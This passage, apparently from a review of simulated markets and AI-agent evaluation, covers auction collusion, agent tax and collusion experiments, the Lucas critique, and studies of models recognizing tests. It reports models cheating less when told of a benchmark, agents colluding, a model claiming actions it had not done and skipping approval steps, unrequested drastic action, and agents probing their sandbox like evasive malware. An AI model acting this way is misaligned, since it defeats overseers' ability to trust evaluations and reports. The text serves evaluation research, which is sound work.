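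The laboratory experiments couldn't measure what licenses were worth to real companies, because the experimenters had chosen the values. They also came too late for the largest questions because, as Plott notes, the government had already decided whether to hold an auction, what to sell and when. Participants in an experiment play by the rules they are given, but real companies hired consultants and promoted rules that would favor them or hurt their competitors.

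Some real bidders also used the last three digits of their bids to identify themselves or to name a market where they would retaliate if a rival outbid them. In 1997 the FCC announced a $650,000 fine against Mercury PCS for bids that the agency considered an invitation to collude. Banks and colleagues partly blame the decision to make bidders' identities public, which helped companies coordinate. The FCC responded with more complex rules, and when bidders found new ways to exploit those, it added more.

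### Workers and a tax planner that learn together

In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues replaced the paid volunteers with programs that learn by trial and error. These simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. They differ in skill, and each is rewarded for money and penalized for work. Another program, the planner, makes the rules by setting the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is divided equally among the workers.

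The workers learn to do as well as they can under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes lead to the best results once the workers respond. Because each side keeps changing the problem the other must solve, training can become unstable. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first and then introduced taxes gradually.

One of the planner's goals was to maximize

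$$\text{equality} \times \text{productivity}$$

where equality runs from 0, when one worker has all the income, to 1, when everyone has the same. If total income is 1,000 and equality is 0.5, the score is 500. A tax that reduces income to 900 but raises equality to 0.6 scores 540, so the planner prefers it.

In a very simple economy, the planner arrived at the tax that is optimal in economic theory, which is a useful check on the method. In the richer economy, its taxes did better than the alternatives. An earlier, 2020 version of the work reported a 16% improvement over standard policies, including economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula. The planner achieved this even though workers had learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes.

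The 2020 version also tested a tax designed by the planner on people recruited online. The planner's tax balanced equality and productivity only about as well as Saez's formula did, although it did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. The simulated workers' responses were therefore a poor guide to the size of its advantage with people.

### Language models under different rules

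Language models can read a new rule and respond to it without retraining, so experiments with them are quicker to set up. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared three sets of rules in a simulated market where models had divided products among themselves instead of competing. The first set had no rule against collusion, the second added a written prohibition to the models' instructions, and the third used published penalties, which software enforced when it found evidence of coordination.

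The researchers ran the market 90 times under each set of rules, using six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rule and 5.6% of runs with enforced penalties. A written prohibition alone made no reliable difference. An evaluator who simulates a new law only by adding its text to the agents' instructions may therefore get a very different result from one who also simulates enforcement. But the benefit of enforcement depends on the software finding evidence of collusion, and a real competition authority would need access to similar records.

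In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had agents repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone in their group. The agents could choose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Some models kept cooperation high, while others, including OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, often failed to cooperate. In a 2006 experiment with a similar choice, people were reluctant to join the group with sanctions at first, but eventually they all did, and most of them contributed a lot. The same rules can evidently lead to cooperation among people and some models but not among other models.

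Small procedural rules can also matter, such as the requirement in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments that agents read their messages before checking out. These studies each cover only a few rules in a few artificial settings, so they are better evidence that rules can change agents' behavior than of how much a particular law would change it.

### A simulated AI industry

Some proposed rules apply to the companies that build agents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated an industry with six AI developers, an organization that publishes benchmark scores, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models made decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, while customers followed fixed rules. Each run covered 40 simulated months.

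The main experiment tested whether keeping a benchmark's questions private would bring scores closer to customers' satisfaction, since developers can train for public questions. The researchers compared 13 public benchmarks with private versions of them, running each condition ten times with language models as the developers. Keeping the questions private narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on ten benchmarks but widened it on three, and on those three the gap widened in all ten runs.

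A private version of a benchmark may reward a slightly different mix of skills. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a medical benchmark gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning. A model with a knowledge level of 0.5 and a reasoning level of 0.8 scores 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.605. If the private version weights the two skills equally, the same model scores 0.65. If the score was already higher than customers' satisfaction, the gap widens even though the model is no better at medicine.

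As a check, the researchers gave the private versions exactly the same weights as the public ones. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40–70% of runs, which is what chance would produce. The consistent pattern was therefore caused by the different weights, not the secrecy itself. The researchers chose those weights and did not test whether real private benchmarks have similar ones.

The experiment also gives little evidence about how developers would adapt to the new rule. In runs where developers' decisions followed simple formulas, 93–96% of the change came from scoring the same models differently. Developers' changes to their research made almost no difference on most benchmarks. Developers run by language models may have responded more strongly, but the researchers did not calculate this breakdown for them.

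Researchers can also use a simulation like this to answer questions that real data could not. Dave and colleagues point out that removing the regulator or the funders has no real-world counterpart but takes only a change to the program in a simulation. They have not reported such a test, however, and all their published runs use the same regulator.

When the simulated regulator orders an audit, the developer's research becomes 15% less efficient for three months, so removing the regulator would speed up research simply because the programmers built in that penalty. It would be more informative to see whether developers then spend less on safety, and whether the resulting incidents drive customers away. These effects also depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the programmers did not write them in directly.

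### Fixed and changing institutions

In these experiments, the researchers decide when the rules change, except in *The AI Economist*, where the planner revises the taxes as workers adapt. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, use this distinction in a blueprint for what they call economic world models. These are simulations in which the actions of many agents produce prices, employment and other outcomes, instead of the modeler supplying them. The blueprint includes the institutions in the state of the simulated world and updates them at each step:

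$$I_{t+1} = \Phi(I_t, x_{t+1}, \text{agents' beliefs, actions and resources})$$

Here I is the set of institutions, x is the state of the economy and Φ determines how the rules change. If institutions are fixed, Φ leaves the rules unchanged. Co-evolving institutions change in response to what agents do, as they did in Emergence World when agents voted on proposals.

The blueprint has six levels. Agents become more capable from level 1 to level 4 while the rules stay fixed. The rules begin to evolve at level 5, and at level 6 new data from the real economy continually correct the simulation. Han and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2026, used language models to screen 7,836 candidate papers, and classified 737 as economic world models. Most were at the first three levels, and very few had evolving rules.

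Fixed rules are better for measuring what a particular rule does. If the simulated regulator changes the penalty halfway through a run, the evaluator can no longer tell which penalty caused the result. But when testing whether a policy would last, it is better to let the rules and the agents' behavior change in response to each other. A simulation of the first spectrum auction with fixed rules could have revealed collusion, but not the years of new rules and new tricks that followed. It makes sense to start with fixed rules and then let them change in a second set of runs.

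### The Lucas critique

The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that patterns measured under one policy are an unreliable guide to what will happen under another. For example, past data might show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. If a government then raises inflation to create jobs, companies and workers may come to expect higher prices and adjust wages accordingly, and the old pattern can disappear.

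The same problem arises when a marketplace introduces a penalty. In this invented example, sellers' agents make 100 false claims a month about their goods, 90 in public listings and 10 in private chats with buyers. Each false claim earns the seller an extra $20, but making it in a chat costs $5 in extra effort, so most sellers use the listing. The marketplace's scanner detects 50% of false claims in listings and 5% of those in chats. There is no penalty yet, but the marketplace plans a $60 fine for each false claim it detects.

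| Where the seller makes the claim | Profit before the fine | Expected fine | Profit after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | $20 | 0.50 × $60 = $30 | −$10 |
| Private chat | $15 | 0.05 × $60 = $3 | $12 |

With the fine in place, sellers can still make $12 by moving a false claim from a listing to a chat. If they all do so, there will still be 100 false claims a month, but the number the scanner detects will fall from about 45 to 5, so the marketplace may believe that the fine has worked. An analyst who looks only at past records might instead predict that the fine will remove the 90 false claims in listings and leave the 10 in chats.

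More records from before the fine would not correct this forecast, because the fine changes which place is more profitable.

### Do simulated agents adapt the way real ones would?

One reply to Lucas is that a simulation doesn't have to assume that old patterns will continue. Sellers' agents that pursue profit may find the private chat on their own, as the workers in *The AI Economist* found a way to reduce their taxes. Simulation has this advantage over extrapolating from records only if the simulated market has a private chat and the agents have enough time or skill to discover its value.

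The reply is weaker when simulated agents adapt differently from the people or companies they represent. A language model may obey a rule because its instructions include it, while a real company would ask its lawyers what the rule allows. A company can also lobby against the rule or leave the market. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, developers can neither enter nor leave the industry.

Such differences can even reverse a result. Dave and colleagues ran a small comparison in which developers could pay the benchmark's operator for extra attempts and early access. Allowing this had opposite effects on market concentration depending on whether language models or simple formulas controlled the developers. A regulator who saw only one version could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

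Testing a new rule is also difficult because developers can retrain their agents in response to it. If a law made developers pay for unauthorized purchases, they might train their shopping agents to ask for confirmation more often. A simulation that uses today's shopping agent would miss this change, even if the agent adapts well during a run. Users may also check fewer purchases once they know that someone else will cover the loss.

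Letting institutions evolve doesn't solve this problem either. Han and colleagues warn that a simulation can reach a high level of their blueprint and still produce inconsistent results for a new policy if its learned parts reflect data from the old one. Those parts must be retrained on what happens under the new policy, which in a simulation means training on simulated behavior.

The reply to Lucas is stronger for sellers' agents, which would also be language models in reality, than for the managers, developers and customers behind them.

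Evaluators can test a rule against agents that adapt in different ways. To test a fine for false claims, for example, they could use sellers that keep their old habits, sellers run by different language models, and sellers rewarded for finding loopholes. They could also pay people to play sellers, as experimental economists do. If the number of remaining false claims ranges from 10 to 100 across these groups, the forecast depends mainly on how sellers adapt, and an average would hide this.

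The marketplace can also look for a rule that depends less on the answer. If it keeps the $60 fine but detects 30% of false claims in chats, the expected fine is $18, and a seller loses an average of $3 on each false claim. Lying then doesn't pay in either place, so the rule should deter any seller that cares about profit and understands the odds. A seller could still get around the rule by making the claim elsewhere, such as in a phone call. The sellers rewarded for finding loopholes are the most likely to find one if it exists.

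## Do agents act differently when they recognize a simulation?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It could change how an AI agent working for a seller responds to a simulated fine, which deters the agent only if it treats the money as real. The agent might ignore the fine, or it might follow the rules more carefully than it would in a real market.

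### What the measures of awareness show

To measure whether recognizing a simulation changes what an agent does, researchers have to change what the agent believes about its situation, keep everything else the same and compare its behavior. They can also count how often a model mentions being tested, unprompted, in its answers or written reasoning, or ask it whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. These methods can show whether a model recognizes a test, but not whether it then acts differently.

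A simple formula shows how these measures fit together:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{rate without recognition} + q \times \Delta$$

Here q is the share of runs in which the agent recognizes the simulation, and Δ is the average change that recognition causes in those runs. Suppose a shopping agent would overspend in 20% of runs if it believed the market was real, but recognition lowers that rate by 15 percentage points. If the agent recognizes the simulation in 80% of runs, the evaluators will measure an overspending rate of 20 − 0.8 × 15 = 8%.

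Unprompted mentions give a lower bound on q, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's ability to identify tests when asked is probably closer to an upper bound. An agent busy with a purchase may never consider whether it is being tested unless asked.

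A small q limits the possible error even if Δ is unknown. If q is 5%, recognition can shift the measured rate by at most 5 percentage points. That is small for a behavior that occurs in 40% of runs, but it is 100 times the shopping agent's assumed rate of 50 incidents per 100,000 tasks. For rare behaviors, evaluators therefore need to know Δ as well.

A model's mentions of tests are only loosely related to whether it recognizes one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that shifting open models' internal activity toward a pattern associated with tests made them mention tests more often, though the size of the effect varied by model. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied coding models that had learned to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests. They resampled one model's reasoning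 until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model still used type hints more often in tests, by 7 percentage points, and a second model did so by 65. Because the models were deliberately trained to do this, the experiment shows that reading a model's reasoning can miss such a habit, but not how common such habits are.

### How easily models spot ordinary tests

Williams and colleagues applied several measures to GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations and traditional tests. For the second column of the table, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Scheming means secretly working against the people in charge.

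| Source of the transcripts | Labeled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

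A developer who looked only for explicit mentions would conclude that GPT-5.2 hardly ever noticed the reward-hacking tests, although the detector identified all of them. The detector also labeled about one in 19 real conversations as a test, often because a user was trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. The 5.12% rate for replayed conversations is therefore about as low as anyone could expect.

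The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Evaluators can easily remove these, but a detector may find subtler ones. Replay avoids most such signs because real users wrote the messages, but it can't be used for a market that has no records. All the replayed conversations were also chats rather than agents' work.

### Making a simulation more convincing

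Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to improve Petri, an open-source tool for finding misbehavior. In a Petri audit, a language model called the auditor receives a short instruction, such as "test whether the model hides a mistake". The auditor then invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools for up to 30 turns.

Their first technique, critique refinement, revises everything the auditor does before the tested model sees it:

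1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user's message or a tool's response.
2. A copy of the tested model criticizes the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the tested model compares the two versions and keeps the more convincing one.

In the main version, the auditor starts with four drafts and revises each one twice. The four resulting drafts then compete in a knockout tournament, and the audit continues with the winner.

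The second technique, a deployment harness called DISH, runs the tested model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code. A program intercepts the messages between the model and the software and controls what the model sees. The model therefore gets the same standing instructions, tool definitions and automatic reminders as it would in real work, whereas ordinary audits use invented instructions and tools.

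The researchers measured success by the realism win rate, which would be 50% for a perfect simulation. A copy of the tested model again judged the simulated transcripts against real ones. The first two columns of results cover 149 audit instructions, and the last two cover 24 instructions for coding tasks.

| Tested model | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audit | With deployment harness |
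|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining the techniques gave the highest win rate for every model in the coding audits, but with so few instructions, the harness's improvement was statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Models mentioned tests unprompted about as often with the harness as without it, but less often with critique refinement.

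Stronger models can easily tell even the improved audits from real use. The win rate depends on the judge's skill as well as on the simulation. In a related experiment, the small model Haiku 4.5 preferred ordinary audits to real transcripts 66% of the time, while Opus 4.7 did so only 3% of the time. A simulated market that convinces today's shopping agent may therefore not convince its successor, so evaluators have to measure the win rate again for each new model.

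Critique refinement is also expensive. When the researchers spent a similar amount on longer audits with many attempts, they found more misbehavior, but the audits were less realistic. They think longer audits are better for provoking misbehavior in current models, which rarely seem to game tests, and that critique refinement will be better if models start gaming them.

### Why more realistic audits found different misbehavior

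Realism often conflicts with the purpose of a test. An audit might need documented fraud, a manager who bluntly orders the agent to ignore it, and nobody else the agent can contact. Few real work sessions look like this, so revisions that make the conversation more ordinary can remove part of the situation the evaluator wanted to study.

Adherence to the original instructions fell for all four models, with the largest drop for GPT-5.5, from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced this drop to the critiques. About 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took the audit's specific goal into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. In a small trial, adherence recovered when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. Realism also improved in the audits that stayed close to their instructions, so drift into easier scenarios does not fully explain the gains.

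The revised, more realistic audits were longer, less blunt and more gradual, and models misbehaved differently in them. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worst behavior was mostly drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits no longer included what had triggered this behavior, and GPT-5.5 instead raised its concerns with the people it was working for. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests, but it went along with similar harm when a plausible colleague included it in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it had not done, and it skipped approval steps that the more realistic instructions had introduced.

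Overall misbehavior scores rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. Because the scenarios changed along with their realism, the increases do not show that recognition had been hiding misbehavior in those three models. To isolate the effect of recognition, researchers have to keep the scenario the same.

### Does recognition itself change behavior?

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) reports one of the largest effects in a recent model. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it to do so. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from one environment and a couple of days' work,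 but a 27-point drop would invalidate most safety tests. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed grading, so its low rate in obvious traps did not mean that it was honest elsewhere.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of a test and less when researchers added it. On the Alignment Forum, bharadwaj describes work by the company Goodfire and AISI in which newer open models mentioned tests more often, which made them seem safer than they were.

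The best evidence against a general effect comes from OpenAI. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks in which agents came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or incorrect.

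All six models also did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what one would expect if agents behaved better when they recognized a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. An agent that misunderstands a safety test can therefore look more dangerous than it is.

But the announcement may have made little difference because the agents already recognized nearly every test, as the detector did in the work by Williams and colleagues. The finding is strong evidence that announcing a test has little effect in these settings, but weaker evidence that recognizing a test has little effect. It would help to see how agents act when they believe a test is real work.

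Both sets of results make sense if an agent's behavior depends more on what it guesses the test rewards than on merely recognizing a test. The sentence that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* similarly found that the open model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its limits. The researchers then inserted such thoughts into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of the 11 insertions changed compliance in the predicted direction.

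A shopping agent might bluff more than usual if it thinks a simulated market is a bargaining contest, or reveal its customer's budget if it thinks the market is an honesty test. Recognizing a simulation can also make an agent less careful, as when Mythos 5 reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of one. Evaluators therefore can't correct for recognition by adjusting every result in the same direction.

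Some experiments use steering, which makes a model more or less aware of a test by changing its internal activity instead of using written prompts. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) explains a weakness of this method. The internal pattern for "this is a test" may overlap with the pattern that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Steering would then change behavior directly, even if the model's beliefs about the test had no effect.

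Developers have better figures on whether models recognize tests than on how that recognition changes their behavior. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, internal readings connected recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model safer or more dangerous.

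### When the future itself looks like a test

An agent in a simulated future market might encounter a dispute tool it has never seen, a date years after its training, and a law it knows does not exist. Any of these could make the agent suspect a test, however carefully the evaluators built the market.

Models sometimes treat accurate information about the present as false. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post, reports that Google's Gemini 3 was given the date November 18, 2025 and concluded that it must be in the future. The model also treated GPT-5, which already existed, as part of an imagined future. An agent like this would probably distrust a simulated 2029 even if the evaluators had predicted every detail correctly.

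A simulation should sometimes reproduce such doubts. If a company keeps using an old model while the market changes, the same doubts may arise in the real market. But by 2029 most companies will probably use newer models whose training data covers the dispute tool and the law. A 2026 model's doubts would be misleading evidence of how those models would act.

An unfamiliar setting may not be enough to make agents suspect a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested open models in scenarios that tempt agents to misbehave, and found that their awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. If this also holds for markets, an agent asked to buy a laptop might suspect little even if the market is unfamiliar. It might be much more suspicious of a strangely convenient chance to steal, even in a familiar market.

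The usual ways of improving realism work poorly for future settings. The realism win rate requires real transcripts, and a market that does not exist yet has none. Evaluators could compare the simulation with today's shopping sessions, but a judge would then mark it down for the changes they want to test. Critique refinement could do more damage, because a critic asked how to make a conversation look real might suggest replacing the new dispute tool with an ordinary refund form.

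Evaluators can avoid this by letting the critic revise details such as the style of messages or the contents of an inbox, but not the future conditions. They can also build a present-day version of the market with the same software and compare it with real shopping sessions. If a judge can easily tell them apart, the simulation is unconvincing even without any future features. The shopping agent can also run in the software it uses in real work, as the coding agents did with DISH.

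### Telling the agent

Evaluators could tell the agent that the market is hypothetical and ask it to act as it would if the market were real. This would remove the need to disguise the simulation and give the agent the same information in every run. But they would be testing an agent that knows that nothing is at stake, and the Fable 5.2 experiment suggests that such an agent may behave much better than usual.

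Researchers have told agents that they are being tested, as in the experiments above, but apparently have not told them that a scenario is a hypothetical future and checked whether their behavior carries over. The exact wording of such statements matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that had learned to add a marker to its output when it detected a test. Telling the model that the situation was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while saying that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a deployed model.

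Telling an agent that it is in a simulation is more useful for measuring how its beliefs about the test affect its behavior than for removing that effect. Evaluators can run the same market with and without the announcement. If the rates of overspending differ widely, the agent's beliefs about the test affect the result. Matching rates are only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognized the simulation in both cases. Evaluators should also make sure that the announcement is true, which it was not in Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents.

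### Introducing the future gradually

An agent might find a new market more believable if it watched the market develop. It could start in today's shops, read a notice about the dispute tool a simulated month later, and learn about the new law after that. The more realistic Petri audits also unfolded gradually, which is consistent with this idea, but they changed in several other ways too.

Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gave agents new tools, skills and specialist helpers in stages, across 802 tasks. It measures how well agents cope with these changes, not whether they suspect a test, so it doesn't show whether agents act differently when they recognize a simulation. However, some agents became worse at tasks they had previously solved simply because they had more tools or helpers available. If a shopping agent starts to overspend after several changes, evaluators therefore need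 to check whether it has become confused before concluding that it overspent because it recognized the simulation. They could give a second group of agents all the changes at once, then compare how competent each group is and whether it suspects a test.

### Comparing a harmless future with the tested one

Evaluators can also measure how much suspicion unfamiliarity causes by itself. They build a future market in which the agent only has to make an ordinary purchase, and compare it with the same market when the agent has a chance to abuse the dispute tool. Present-day versions of both complete the design. These invented figures show how often a detector might label each one a test:

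| Market | Ordinary purchase | Chance to abuse a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 30% | 60% |
| Future | 70% | 90% |

Here the future market makes the agent 40 percentage points more likely to suspect a test even during ordinary purchases, where nothing tempts it. If evaluators find that it asks for confirmation of these purchases twice as often in the future market as in the present one, unfamiliarity alone makes it more cautious. Its restraint with the dispute tool may come from the same caution and could fade once the market becomes familiar.

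Nobody appears to have tried this full comparison. Ahlqvist and colleagues came closest when they recreated 50 ordinary coding sessions, starting each from a real user's first message. With either technique alone, the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the simulations were recognizable even without a suspicious task. An evaluator who tests only the tempting version of a market could therefore wrongly attribute the agent's suspicion to the temptation.

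### What malware analysts learned

Computer security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They run suspicious programs in isolated machines, but some malicious programs check for signs of such a machine and behave harmlessly if they find any. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent with tools could likewise examine its surroundings and adjust its behavior. As researchers disguised their test machines better, malware got better at detecting them, so Aonzo and colleagues expect no permanent solution for agents either. In AISI's sandbox study, an agent identified the institute by examining its surroundings.

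The comparison between agents and evasive malware has limits, which the researchers partly acknowledge. Criminals write malware to evade analysis, while developers build most agents to be useful. Agents that do worse in tests than in real work also don't behave like evasive malware. But the practical advice doesn't depend on bad intentions, since an agent's mistaken guess about a test can distort the results as much as deliberate deception.

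Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same tasks with different versions of the surrounding software and reporting the worst result. This is sensible when deciding whether to release an agent, but the worst result overestimates the typical rate. If an agent overspends 10% of the time in all five versions of a market, and evaluators run each version 20 times, the worst version will show a rate of about 18% on average. Evaluators should therefore report all five results and test the worst version again with new runs.

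The researchers also suggest letting agents use realistic interfaces while blocking irreversible actions, and repeating audits at unpredictable times after release. For the shopping agent, auditors could repeat the audit once the first real sellers' agents appear, when the new market no longer looks fictional.

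## When do the results reflect the experimenter's design instead of the agents?

A simulated market can mislead evaluators even if no agent suspects a test. Suppose the evaluators tell the sellers' agents to bargain ruthlessly, then report that markets full of agents make shoppers overpay. Their instruction may have caused the overpayment. Other choices, such as how many markets they run and what they count as harm, can also create a false finding or hide a real one.

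### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviews 576 studies from 350 papers in which language models simulated collective behavior, such as cooperation or the spread of rumors. PIMMUR is an acronym for six criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | Agents have only a name and a number of friends | 85.4% |
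| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | The prompt tells a single agent that ten others chose A | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they learn | Each agent only rephrases the last message | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't push agents toward the expected result | The prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | The instructions closely copy a famous experiment | 37.7% |
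| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | They compare the results only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

The percentages cover only studies that reported enough detail to judge. Of the 576 studies, 14 (2.4%) clearly met all six criteria, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. The rest failed none that the researchers could check, so as many as 8.9% of the 576 could have met all six.

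The researchers tested for unawareness by showing six recent models each study's instructions and asking what the experiment was about. The models identified it in 65.2% of cases. This is probably an upper limit on recognition during the experiments, since the researchers asked directly. Classic bargaining games were especially easy to identify. Most simulations of open-ended societies passed the test, as did 36.7% of simulations of markets and prices.

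The same six models judged whether each study's prompts could steer agents toward the behavior under study. On average, they flagged 50.6% of the prompts, but this is only a rough estimate. Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27% and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human reviewers averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often objected to personality traits that the reviewers considered a legitimate way to make agents differ. Reading a prompt also can't establish that it predetermined the outcome, although the paper's abstract says the flagged prompts did.

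### Two results that changed

The researchers also reran five published experiments, which is stronger evidence than reading prompts. In one of the original experiments, 30 agents discussed a false news story for 20 rounds. The prompt told them that people tend to favor information that fits their beliefs and instructed them to do the same. By the end, an average of 56% of agents across all the stories believed the one they discussed. When the researchers deleted that instruction, the average fell to 33%, so the effect shrank but did not disappear. In nearly every rerun with a false scientific claim, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, no agents still believed it after five rounds. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

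The second experiment concerned social balance, the theory that relationships settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original study, three agents were told who liked and disliked whom, then asked whether their new opinion of each of the others was positive or negative. The relationships were balanced in 61% of cases. In the new version, agents had distinct personalities, learned about the relationships through conversation and described their opinions freely. The share of balanced cases fell to 34%. An agent whose two friends were enemies of each other typically remarked on the conflict but stayed friends with both, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

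Having the agents talk made almost no difference by itself, and the researchers mainly blame the original prompts for making the theory recognizable. But hiding the relationships also removed information that any agent would need to take sides, even one that had never heard of the theory. The drop may therefore overstate the effect of recognizing the theory.

Not every result changed. In an experiment on how social networks grow, a few agents still ended up with far more friends than the others. The researchers chose five experiments that already violated at least one criterion, so the reruns don't show how many of the 576 findings would fail.

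### Which criteria matter for a test of agents?

The audit covers claims about human society and excludes studies of how a group of machines behaves. The sellers' agents in the shopping agent's market therefore don't need to resemble people. Giving each one a different personality could even make the market less realistic if most real sellers used the same assistant.

Leading prompts still influence results. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues' simulated town, the description of the arson tool limits its use to agents whose character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This discourages arson in general but also suggests a reason for it.

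An agent's role can affect the results even more. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town to test their own software for enforcing rules. Every agent ran on the same Grok model, but in one study a single agent committed 827 of the 917 crimes. That agent's profile, taken from the original town, recommends physical confrontations. The researchers had also raised the rewards for crime until a town without enforcement had at least ten crimes a day. The number of crimes is therefore weak evidence of how violent Grok is without such a profile and such rewards.

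An instruction to behave badly is legitimate if a real operator might give it and the evaluators treat it as an experimental condition, as in BazaarBench. Recognizable setups are also a problem, because a shopping agent that recognizes a famous bargaining game may play the textbook strategy instead of bargaining as it would for a customer.

Simulated customers and officials do have to resemble people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) recreated social science experiments with language models as participants, and the models did not consistently reproduce the human results. The agent that best matched the studies' conclusions was not the one that best matched the effect sizes. For example, simulated customers might object to a cancellation fee, as real customers would, but be a poor guide to how many real customers would leave because of it.

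### Changing details that should not matter

Evaluators can easily delete a leading sentence, but details that look harmless can affect results just as much. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The prompt described the same strategic personality either in a paragraph or as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower when agents received the list. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Changing how the prompt presented the game's history had little effect, so it is hard to guess which details matter.

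The paper therefore calls for robustness audits. In these audits, researchers state their claim and decide in advance which results would show that it still holds. They then vary the model, the wording of the prompts, the agents' profiles and the interaction protocol, which determines who can contact whom and when. They report which conclusions held and which choices they did not test.

A conclusion can still be useful if some changes to the experiment alter the result. In a simulated social network, starting with slightly more connections between like-minded users raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%. Real networks also differ in how connected like-minded users are, so this result helps define where the finding applies. A 76-point difference caused by a bulleted list doesn't help define that.

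Evaluators should always give the shopping agent the prompt it will have after release, since that prompt is part of the product, but vary the sellers' prompts and models. Three models, three wordings and two protocols make 18 versions of the market, and running each version ten times takes 180 runs. This may be too expensive for an early exploration, and the paper allows lighter audits in such cases. Its requirements are strictest for simulations that inform policy.

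### Too little variety

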